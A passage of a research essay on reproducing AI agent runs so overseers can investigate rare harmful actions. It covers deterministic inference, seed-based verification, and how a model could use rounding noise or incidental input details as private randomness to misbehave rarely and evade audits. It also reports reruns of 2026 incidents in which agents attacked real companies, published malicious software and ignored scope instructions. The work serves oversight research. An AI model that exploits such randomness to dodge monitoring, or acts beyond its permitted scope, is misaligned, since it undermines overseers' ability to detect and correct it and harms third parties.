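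| What differed between the runs | vLLM, normal | vLLM, batch-invariant | SGLang, deterministic | Vosti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 70 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
| Size of the prompt chunks | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Generating text or reading it back | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
| Reuse of stored results | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

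These comparisons count a difference in any bit of the scores, and many such differences would not change the token.

The third row matters most when an overseer starts a replay in the middle of a run. The disk-cleaning agent originally generated its reasoning one token at a time. In a replay from just before the deletion, the server instead processes the recorded reasoning as part of the prompt, many tokens at once. If the software gives different results for these two ways of processing the same tokens, it may calculate slightly different odds for the deletion even if the log is complete.

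Vosti, the system that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition, uses the same GPU routines whatever the server is doing. It reuses stored results only after checking that they came from exactly the same preceding tokens. A computer-checked proof covers the part of the software that schedules requests, and a separate program checks that the GPU routines perform the same operations in the same order. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the normal modes of both vLLM and SGLang. It runs on a single GPU, and the proof holds only if the compiler and chip behave as expected.

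### Fixing the hardware and software

None of these guarantees automatically carries over to another type of chip. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that lets outsiders verify an answer by running the model again. Both runs must use the same type of GPU, driver and software package. In a test with 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs, the scores and tokens matched bit for bit in all 10,000 runs. The service's own GPU routines ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of the standard ones.

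No runs matched between an A100 and an H100, but a match required every score to be identical, and the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. If one score changes by 0.0000001, the boundary between two tokens moves by at most 0.000000025, so fewer than one draw in 40 million would select a different token. The 0% match rate therefore does not mean that the texts usually differed. When scores differ this little between chips, an overseer could often reproduce an incident's text on a newer chip, but could not treat a mismatch as proof that somebody had altered the log.

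Alves and colleagues also traced some differences between runs to faulty memory. They dealt with this by turning on error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits.

### Checking a text without reproducing it

An overseer who cannot reproduce a run exactly can still check whether its tokens fit the recorded seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets customers test whether a company is running the model it advertises. The checker needs the weights, the sampling method and the seed. It feeds the finished text back into a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores for the possible tokens at every position in one pass. At each position, the checker adds the random numbers that the seed determines, as in the Gumbel-max trick, and compares the token in the text with the token that has the highest total. The suspicion score for the token in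 the text is the gap between the two totals, which is zero if the tokens are the same.

Rounding can produce only small gaps, while a different model or seed produces larger ones. The checker also reads the original tokens at every step, so a mismatch at one position does not carry over to later ones. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, an ordinary rerun would reproduce a full 100-token answer only 13% of the time, although almost every token would pass the check.

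Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. They averaged the suspicion scores over many tokens to tell honest set-ups from faulty ones. When the company had secretly compressed the weights to four bits, 300 tokens were enough for near-perfect detection. Detecting a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens. Detecting that the model's stored intermediate results had been compressed to eight bits, a subtler change, took 1,000 to 5,000.

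Knowing the seed made the check much harder to fool. A simpler check measures only how likely the text is, on average, under the model. Karvonen and colleagues fooled it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the original's. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the compression.

The method worked less well when the honest set-ups included several kinds of hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores did not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a fault that made the sampler pick one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored good detection.

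These tests targeted faults that affect a whole service, and Karvonen and colleagues note that a single token rarely gives enough evidence, though in some cases it might. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's log records a draw of 0.9994 but lists the action as compressing old logs. That could be correct only if the probability of deletion was below 0.06% instead of 0.1%. The gap between the two tokens' scores would have to be off by about 0.5, four times as much as in Yuan and colleagues' example with "know" and "have". A discrepancy that large would give the overseer good reason to suspect the record. A log that passes this check, like a successful replay, confirms only that the record is consistent.

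### What the log of an agent must contain

For each answer, EigenAI records the model, the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version, the sampling settings and the seed. It can also record a *hash* of any documents or tool outputs that the prompt refers to. A hash is a short code computed from a document that changes if the document changes, so it shows whether a stored copy is genuine. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, so the developer has to keep the document too.

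An agent's log must contain exact copies of everything that entered the context, in the order it arrived. For the disk-cleaning agent, this includes any standing instructions, the user's request, and the list of folders with its note about weekends. It also includes the date and time if the agent could see them. If the agent acted on a Friday evening and the overseer replays the run on a Tuesday with the live clock, the note has quite different implications. The log must also include any web pages the agent read and record which tools failed or took too long to respond. If two tools ran at once, the log must show which result came back first.

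Recorded results stop being useful once the agent does something new. If an edited rerun makes the agent inspect the audit records instead of deleting them, the log does not contain what the agent would have found. The overseer then needs a copy of the server as it was at the time, or a simulation of it.

Complete logs can contain passwords and private messages. EigenAI encrypts them and splits the key among several parties, so that only approved software can read them during a dispute. Even with complete logs, a developer that replaces its GPUs and updates its drivers every year may be unable to reproduce last year's incidents bit for bit.

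### Whether the random number generator is sound

An overseer can reuse a recorded seed even if the generator is poor, but the test results may then be misleading. A faulty generator that never returned a number above 0.999 would hide the disk-cleaning agent's deletion from every test. Faults elsewhere in the sampler matter too. Karvonen and colleagues report that a fault in Anthropic's serving software went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the most likely tokens from being selected and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The overseer should check that the sampler worked properly before blaming the model for a strange action.

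*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys how machine-learning software chooses its seeds, mostly for training and privacy protection, and finds no common policy. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's store of unpredictable events, such as the timing of keystrokes, but uses the clock on some Windows machines. JAX requires the user to supply a seed. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. None of the projects studied reports running its generators through a standard set of statistical tests.

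A fixed default seed makes runs easy to replay, but it could give every test the same draws. Seeds from a clock vary, but outsiders can guess them. In one of Prabhu and colleagues' examples, an attacker who knows a server's start time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try. An untrusted model that could work out its own seed would be a bigger problem, because it might then predict some of its draws. It is safer to take a fresh seed from the operating system for each run, store it where the model cannot read it, and test the generator regularly. Prabhu and colleagues' safeguard, RNGGuard, searches a program for functions that use random numbers and replaces insecure ones as the program runs. This slows the program moderately, while testing the numbers as they are generated slows it a great deal.

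### Whether rounding noise is private randomness

Experiments show that other users' requests can change the text a model produces from the same input and seed. An overseer who did not record those requests may be unable to reproduce the text. An untrusted model might be able to use this variation deliberately, but that is conjecture, because the experiments measured it in models that had no reason to exploit it.

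With greedy decoding, a model could in theory give two words almost equal probabilities, so that rounding determines which one is chosen. This is much harder if the sampler draws at random, because the model would need to place the boundary between the two words extremely close to a draw it has no access to. It could instead write many ordinary words and make a later action depend on the exact wording, so that a single altered word would change the outcome. If noise independently altered 2% of tokens, roughly the upper limit in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, 100 tokens would contain about 14 bits of unpredictability, more than the ten needed for a one-in-1,024 event. But the model would have to track its wording very precisely, and the noise might not vary much on a server with a steady load.

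Developers can also remove most of the noise. Batch-invariant computation, CoRun, LLM-42 and Vosti all stop other users' requests from affecting the result, within the limits of each system, and error correction fixes most memory faults. Any remaining noise hampers prediction more than investigation. Before a run, an overseer with the seed would have to follow two or three possible continuations from every close choice, and the number of continuations grows quickly. After the run, the log records each token the sampler selected, and the overseer can identify the few places where rounding might have changed the selection.

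## Whether a model can find randomness elsewhere

The folder list, the time, the user's wording and the results of the disk-cleaning agent's commands all change from day to day. The developer can't control any of these by controlling the sampler. Even with greedy decoding, an agent could follow a fixed rule based on such details and delete the audit log only once in a thousand runs.

### How a fixed rule can look random

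In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium requires the players to randomise. This is puzzling, because a player in such an equilibrium does equally well with any of the moves and so has no particular reason to choose them at the right rates. The economist John Harsanyi explained this in 1973 with what is now called the *purification theorem*. Suppose each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player can see. Each player then almost always has a single best action and takes it without a random draw, but the action looks random to the other players. In almost all games, the rates of the actions approach those of the original equilibrium as the variations shrink towards zero.

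Suppose auditing a run of the disk-cleaning agent lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 but prevents a loss of 1,000 if the agent has deleted the log. The agent gains 1 from an unaudited deletion, loses 9 from an audited one, and gets 0 for complying. If the agent deletes the log with probability $p$ and the overseer audits with probability $a$, the overseer is indifferent when $1000p = 1$ and the agent is indifferent when $(1-a) - 9a = 0$. In equilibrium, the agent deletes the log in 0.1% of runs and the overseer audits 10% of runs.

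Now suppose that deletion is worth a little more to the agent on some runs, by an amount $x$ that depends on the exact size of the audit log and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.01. The cost of an audit also varies, between 1 and 1.01, with how busy the reviewers are. The agent gains from deleting whenever

$$1 - 10a + x > 0$$

In the new equilibrium, the overseer audits just under 10.1% of runs, those for which the reviewers are least busy. At that rate, the agent gains from deleting the log only when $x$ is in about the top thousandth of its range. Neither side draws at random, and each has a definite reason for each action, but the agent still seems to delete the log at random once in a thousand runs.

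The payoffs don't need to vary. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) shows that, under fairly weak conditions on what the players know, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a fixed rule and hardly change anyone's average payoff, whatever the others do. Roughly, the player has to observe something that varies finely and that the others can't work out.

An overseer with the model's weights may be able to work out a fixed rule that the model uses in place of random draws. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (Reny and Robson, 2004) analyses players who think their opponent might discover their mixed strategy. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads 90% of the time loses an average of 0.8 points per round to an opponent who discovers this, while a player who shows heads half the time loses nothing on average. The risk of discovery gives players a reason to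 randomise evenly. Reny and Robson interpret a mixed equilibrium as partly deliberate randomisation and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which odds a player will use. By the same reasoning, a strategic model that expected its overseer to discover a fixed rule would have a reason to prefer real random draws, but those come from the developer's sampler.

### Turning uneven details into even odds

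Details in an agent's input are rarely spread as evenly as the sampler's draws. Shaltiel, in *An introduction to randomness extractors*, measures the usable randomness in a source by its *min-entropy*, which depends only on the source's most likely value:

$$H_\infty(X) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\max_x P(X=x)}$$

The source must have a min-entropy of at least $m$ bits for a rule to turn it into $m$ fair coin tosses. For ten tosses, this means that no value of the source can have a probability above 1 in 1,024, because the sequence of tosses that the rule assigned to that value would then be too likely.

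Min-entropy can be much lower than ordinary entropy, which is an average. Suppose the folder list is identical on half of all runs and otherwise takes one of about a million equally likely forms. Its ordinary entropy is about 11 bits, but its min-entropy is only one bit, so no rule can get more than one fair toss from it. To act rarely, a model doesn't need fair tosses, only a group of inputs with the right combined probability. An agent that deleted the log for 2,000 of the million forms would do so about once in a thousand runs. That rate would hold only while the inputs kept the same distribution, which the model does not control.

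High min-entropy is not enough either. Suppose a rule depends on whether the size of a folder in bytes is odd or even. If the server reports sizes only in multiples of 4,096, the answer is always "even", however unpredictable the sizes are. Shaltiel shows that every fixed rule fails in this way for some source with high min-entropy. Any rule that turns a 20-bit number into heads or tails must give the same answer for at least half of the roughly one million possible numbers. A source that produces only those numbers, each with equal probability, has at least 19 bits of min-entropy, but the rule gives the same answer every time.

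A rule can work if the source has a known structure. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a biased coin whose tosses are independent can give fair results if you toss it twice, start again if the results match, and otherwise use the first result. If heads comes up 90% of the time, heads-tails and tails-heads each have a probability of 9%, so the result is fair, though it takes about 11 tosses on average. The method fails if the tosses depend on one another, as details of an input often do. Combining two independent sources can also work, as can adding a short, truly random number to a single source. A language model would normally have to get that number from the sampler, which the overseer controls.

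### From whom the choice is private

Whether a choice is random depends on what the observer knows. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) studies long zero-sum games in which the first player must follow a fixed rule based on a random source $X$, while the opponent sees a signal $Y$ that may reveal something about $X$. It proves that the first player's best guaranteed average payoff depends on $H(X|Y)$, the entropy that remains in $X$ once $Y$ is known.

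Suppose the player in matching pennies sees a fair coin toss before each round, but the opponent sees the same toss in 90% of rounds. Only 0.1 bits per round remain private, so the player loses an average of 0.9 points per round, the same as a player with 0.1 random bits per round in Budinich and Fortnow's version of the game. If the opponent saw every toss, the tosses would be useless to the player. Valizadeh and Gohari also prove that telling the player what the opponent has seen would not help.

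When a deletion by the disk-cleaning agent depends on its inputs, an overseer who has seen only a few of them may be unable to predict it. An overseer with the full log can replay the run and get the same deletion. But the theorem's opponent sees the signal during the game, whereas an overseer may read the log only afterwards. That overseer could not have predicted the deletion without knowing what the folder list would contain.

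Reruns can also show where the variation comes from. The table assumes that the agent deletes the log in 0.1% of runs overall and that the overseer is investigating one of those runs.

| What decides the deletion | Same seed, same input | New seeds, same input | Same seed, incidental details changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sampler's draw at the decision | Always deletes | 0.1% | Always deletes, if the earlier text stays the same |
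| Incidental details of the input | Always deletes | Always deletes | 0.1% |
| Text the model wrote earlier in the run | Always deletes | 0.1% | 0.1% if the change alters that text |

Many cases will be mixtures. Let $q$ be the probability of deletion for a given input, averaged over seeds, and let $p$ be the average of $q$ over all inputs. The total variance in whether the agent deletes the log then splits into two parts:

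$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{E}[q(1-q)] + \operatorname{Var}(q)$$

The variance in whether an agent deletes a log comes partly from the sampler and partly from the inputs. If the agent deletes the log 10% of the time on 1% of inputs and never on the others, the sampler accounts for 90% of the variance and the inputs for 10%. If it always deletes the log on one input in a thousand and never on the others, the inputs account for all of the variance.

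The overseer can find out which details matter by changing them one at a time, for example by altering a timestamp, the order of the folders or the last digits of a file size. An agent's decision can reasonably depend on the age of the audit log, but not on whether the log's size ends in a 3 or a 4. If the agent no longer makes a deletion after such a change, the deletion must have depended on that detail. This does not show that the model was using the detail as a source of randomness, because models can also be sensitive to trivial wording for no useful reason.

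Tests before deployment should therefore vary the inputs as well as the seeds. If one input in a thousand always triggers deletion, running a single input with 1,000 different seeds is only one test for the problem.

### Text that the model generates for itself

A model can also write random-looking text and base a choice on it. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a method of this kind for tasks such as simulating a population or playing games. The text comes from the developer's sampler, so an exact replay reproduces the text and the choice.

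A fixed calculation cannot add entropy to its input. With a 32-bit seed, a given input can lead to at most about 4.3 billion different texts, however long they are. Writing a string before choosing may give the model better control over its odds, but it hides nothing from an overseer who has the seed and the input. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, likewise warn that someone with enough access to the system could predict such text.

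Misaki and Akiba also had a model write 100 strings in sequence at temperature zero, where the sampler uses no random numbers. The strings became more complex and harder to compress when the model reasoned for longer, but this irregularity doesn't make them unpredictable. The digits of pi, for example, can be calculated even though compression software can't find the pattern in them.

### How well models randomise

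Most experiments in this area measure whether a model's choices occur at the requested rates, not whether an overseer with the seed could reproduce them. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared a *base* model, which has learned only to continue text, with *aligned* versions that developers trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The comparison used Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and four aligned versions of each size.

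When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own aligned version gave it most of the time. The base models' answers were much closer to evenly spread, though still clearly worse than a random number generator's. When asked for lists of ten numbers, the aligned models used the numbers more evenly, but their lists most often had no repeats, which would happen by chance in only about one list in 650. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, as random lists do.

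West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that knew the probability of each possible move and chose the best reply. The program was like an overseer who knows the model's probabilities but not which move will be sampled. In the hiding game, the model picks one of seven places and the program searches one. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

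| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Best aligned version | −25.4 | −21.3 | −13.0 | 6.2 |
| Worst aligned version | −40.1 | −50.1 | −55.2 | −38.0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the base models typically gave their most likely move a probability of about 50%, while some aligned models gave theirs a probability close to 100% in some rounds. The aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie. West and Potts suggest that this weakness may be good for safety, because players often use mixed strategies in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

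Misaki and Akiba found less reassuring results. They tested five models on choices with set probabilities and measured the error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the observed rates match the requested ones. The table shows this divergence in thousandths for a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, and for a choice among nine options where one should come up 36% of the time and the others 8% each.

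| Model | Coin, asked directly | Coin, String Seed of Thought | Nine options, asked directly | Nine options, String Seed of Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |

A model that always answered "tails" would score 117.3 on the coin, so GPT-4o probably did that when asked directly. An ordinary random number generator scored 1.9 on the coin and 13.7 on the nine options, because 100 trials rarely match the requested rates exactly. With the new method, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to those figures. DeepSeek-R1 also roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The method was less reliable for models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters,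 which often got the calculations wrong.

Guo and colleagues asked six models released by 2026 for random strings of 16 characters. Every model failed a test of whether it used the 95 available characters evenly. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 but favoured some. They then asked five models for random numbers from five distributions, using three methods: direct requests, String Seed of Thought, and their own refinement, dual-seed comparison. The table shows the results for numbers that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the share of answers below any point and the share that should be below it. With 200 answers, the error for a truly random source would exceed 0.096 only 5% of the time.

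| Model | Asked directly | String Seed of Thought | Dual-seed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

They also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers would have to move, on average, to match the requested distribution. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was 0.300 when asked directly. A model that always gave the same answer, near either 0.72 or 0.28, would score almost exactly 0.717 on the other measure and 0.300 on this one, so Claude probably gave nearly the same answer every time. Dual-seed comparison had the lowest error in 48 of 50 cases across the two measures and all five distributions. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 stayed above 0.096 on every distribution. Most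 of the remaining error came from the strings the models wrote, not from their later calculations, and using strings from an ordinary program reduced it further.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, concludes that language models cannot be random, which seems hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-R1's near-perfect coin. But Hryszko examined the probabilities that seven models gave to every token in their vocabulary, before any sampling. The measure, called entropic deviation, is

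$$\mathrm{ED} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log V}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. It is 0 if every token is equally likely and 1 if a single token is certain. For three large models of the usual transformer design, it averaged about 0.30 even when the input was empty or meaningless, and telling the models to be random hardly changed it.

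A model can be far from random by this measure and still toss a fair coin. If it gives two words a probability of 50% each and no probability to the other 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, its entropic deviation is 0.94. A nonzero deviation therefore shows only that a model doesn't choose evenly among all tokens, and it may still be able to choose evenly between two actions.

The figures also look doubtful. A deviation between 0 and 1 that averages 0.30 can't have a standard deviation above 0.46, and Hryszko reports about 0.44 within each text. The values must therefore have been close to 0 or 1 at nearly every position, which means that at most positions the model treated almost all tokens as equally likely. Text generated that way would be gibberish, so a measurement fault seems more likely. Such a fault could also explain why changing the temperature had almost no effect on these models,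 since a perfectly even or perfectly certain choice stays the same at any temperature.

Hryszko attributes the lack of randomness mainly to the models' weights rather than their inputs, while West and Potts attribute much of it to alignment training. These claims are compatible, because alignment training changes the weights. The three large transformers were all instruction-tuned, and Hryszko did not compare them with their base versions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning.

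West and Potts's results probably differ from Misaki and Akiba's because the aligned Llama models had to pick a move straight away, whereas DeepSeek-R1 could write a long text first. A model that is bad at giving its next word the right probability can still combine many uneven choices into a nearly even one. In a further experiment by Misaki and Akiba, another reasoning model's random numbers became more evenly distributed as it reasoned for longer.

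Guo and colleagues got much worse results from String Seed of Thought than its inventors did, but they used it for a harder task. A biased string can still give a good random choice between two options, but drawing a number between 0 and 1 requires many more outcomes to be equally likely. Guo and colleagues also fixed the strings at 16 characters and tested different models, and they acknowledge that the method was not designed for continuous distributions.

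The lowest probability that Misaki and Akiba requested in their main experiments was about 0.8%, well above the rates that matter most in the testing game. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that frontier models can act at low requested rates with good calibration, especially when their context contains something random. A strategic model would not need perfect calibration. In the game of 1,000 tests, a model would lose about 27% of its expected payoff if it misbehaved at twice the best rate, and about 18% if it misbehaved at half the best rate.

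These experiments measure how models behave when someone asks them to be random, except Hryszko's, which measures the probabilities they compute. They don't show that any model randomises its behaviour to avoid detection, or is disposed to. But given these results, a developer can no longer rely on models being too bad at randomising to avoid detection this way.

### What complete records leave over

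Controlling the seed does not remove variation in the inputs. A developer could run the disk-cleaning agent with the same seed every day, and its behaviour might still change with the folder list. If the inputs are also recorded, the overseer can reproduce that behaviour. This holds even when the agent gets random numbers by running a command, provided the log contains them.

The records have to be nearly complete, because even a small gap can make a choice unpredictable. Suppose a rule makes the choice according to whether the sum of the input's bits is odd or even. As Shaltiel notes, the two results are equally likely if just one of the bits is a fair coin toss, even if all the others are fixed. An overseer who had recorded everything except that bit could only guess the result.

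If the log is missing one bit of input, the overseer can replay the run afterwards with both values and see which one leads to the logged action. If the log omits the milliseconds from a clock that the agent read, there are 1,000 values to try. If the agent follows a rule that triggers deletion one time in a thousand, the overseer would expect to find the true value and about one other that also leads to deletion. This would show that the clock could have decided the outcome, even if the overseer can't tell which value the agent saw. If the missing input is a whole web page, there are far too many possibilities to try.

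An agent that can run programs can also write one that draws a random number and acts on it without returning the number to the model. Replaying the model would then reproduce the program but not necessarily its effect. A reviewer could still read the program in the log, and the developer can run the agent's programs in an environment that records their random numbers and clock readings.

Developers can also reduce the variation before the run. They could show the disk-cleaning agent folder sizes rounded to the nearest gigabyte, the date without the time, and folders in alphabetical order. The agent would still know what it needs to free enough space, but would have fewer irrelevant details to base a choice on. This is harder for an agent that reads web pages or messages, because the exact wording may matter to the task.

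If developers record the seed and every input, the main remaining source of variation inside the model's computation is numerical noise, which they can largely remove.

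## What investigators learned by rerunning real incidents

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated security tests in which AI agents had attacked real people and companies. Both reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts of the original runs.

The agents in these incidents worked towards their assigned goals for hours, and when Anthropic reran them from just before a harmful step, they usually took it again. The investigations show how reruns can help establish how often a behaviour recurs and what causes it. Because the incidents were not rare attacks timed to escape notice, they do not test the method against a model that randomises strategically to keep its misbehaviour rare.

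### Anthropic's incidents and reruns

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes four incidents. In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which means breaking into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic reran three of the incidents:

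- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a real public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into outside systems after its own target had shut down. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target.

Anthropic first found these three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access. That is about one run in 23,500. This rate depends on both how often a model got into such a situation and what it did there. Reruns that start inside an incident measure only what the model does in that situation.

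The investigators cut a transcript at a chosen action, sometimes edited it, and let the model continue. Some reruns lasted a single turn, and in longer ones another Claude model simulated the results of the agent's commands. A language model then judged whether the agent had repeated the behaviour. Anthropic calls some of these reruns "replays", but their outcomes varied, so they were resamples, or edited reruns where the investigators had changed the context. None of the findings required the original random seeds.

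### A stop that rarely recurred

The internal model recognised the real company more than 450 actions after it first broke into an outside system, then declared the company out of scope and ended the attack. When Anthropic resampled the run from the point of recognition for up to 10 actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the resamples. Someone who read only the original transcript might therefore wrongly conclude that the model reliably backs off once it sees that a target is real.

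| Change before the rerun | Stopped within 10 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Identifying details edited to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the target is real | 100% |

The neutral opening is the fairest comparison for the other two, because adding any sentence to the model's reasoning might change what it does. Compared with that 14% baseline, the content of the opening still had a large effect. The 100% figure shows that the model would stop if it concluded that the target was real, but not how often it would reach that conclusion by itself. The low rate without edits suggests that it seldom would.

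A 5.5% chance of stopping in 10 actions could still add up over a long run. If the chance is the same in every stretch of 10 actions, whatever happened before, the probability of stopping at some point in 20 stretches is

$$1-(1-0.055)^{20} \approx 68\%$$

But the stretches may not be independent. In the extreme case, the first stretch determines whether the model ever stops, so its chance of stopping is still 5.5% after 200 actions. In a milder case, the model firmly concludes in half of the continuations that everything is simulated, and never stops. In the other half, it has an 11% chance of stopping in each stretch. The average chance of stopping in the first stretch is again 5.5%, but the chance of stopping within 20 stretches is only 45%.

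Anthropic raises both possibilities and is unsure which is closer to the truth. Longer reruns could help, but the milder case is hard to detect early. In that case, the share of remaining runs that stop would fall only from 5.5% in the first stretch to 5.2% in the second, and would not reach 2.6% until the eleventh. To detect it, the investigators would need many reruns of over 100 actions each, with believable results for every command.

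Reruns from other points helped explain why the attack had started. Earlier in the run, the model had tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns of that period. When the investigators showed it only clear evidence that the internet was real, it never tried to attack those targets, but always began looking for simulated ones instead.

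The investigators also edited the instructions to let the model give up without penalty if its environment had failed. When they started the reruns from the point where the model found that its target had shut down, it abandoned the exercise within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it had debated whether the internet was real, it abandoned the exercise within 10 turns in 40% of reruns. Not being allowed to give up therefore seems to have been one cause of the attack, and a developer can easily change that.

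### Doubts that did not change the action

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but the reruns helped change its assessment.

The investigators reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the software, after editing the preceding command results to include signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, the added doubt should have made attacks less common.

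A blunter edit worked. When a line in the command results stated that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its behaviour thus depended on the evidence only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then tested reminders that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The investigators inserted each reminder as a user message, at different distances from a harmful action.

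| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

All these figures are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 reruns per row. With 20 reruns, the drop from 90% to 55% would be fairly clear, but the later differences could easily be chance. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity influence it more than an instruction does. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

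The 40% figure describes the unusual case where the model has already ignored an instruction, so it does not mean that a reminder in real use would fail 60% of the time. When the investigators placed the reminder three turns back, the model carried on in the recorded turns that followed as if nobody had said anything. A model that had actually received the reminder would have had a 90% chance of stopping at once, and would rarely have produced those three turns.

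Opus 4.7 differed because it had recognised that the company was real and assumed the company was part of the exercise. The investigators tried edits related to each belief.

| Edit | Any contact with the company's systems | Changes, scans or attempts to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
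| Firm note from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about whether the action was permitted changed the model's behaviour far more than evidence about whether the situation was real. The published percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per row. If so, the first two rows differ by a single rerun. With so few reruns, the business record could have lowered the rate by as much as 20 percentage points without the investigators detecting it. Using the same random seeds for each row might have narrowed this range.

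### Rerunning the UK incident from an edited summary

AISI's incident occurred in July 2026, when the institute ran a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times with seven models. It had switched on internet access deliberately and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

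Mythos 5 took actions against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs had been independent, the true rate would probably lie between 11% and 35%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Giving each run its own seed does not prevent this kind of correlation. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its scope.

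Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the incident for AISI. When a long task fills an agent's context, software commonly replaces the earlier text with a summary of the work so far. The investigators produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet was real. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's commands.

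Anthropic's reminders are messages inserted into the middle of a transcript, so they can clash with the turns that follow. Editing a summary avoids this problem by presenting the new fact as something the agent already knew. However, the agent in the incident never saw this summary, so even a rerun without edits does not start from exactly the same context.

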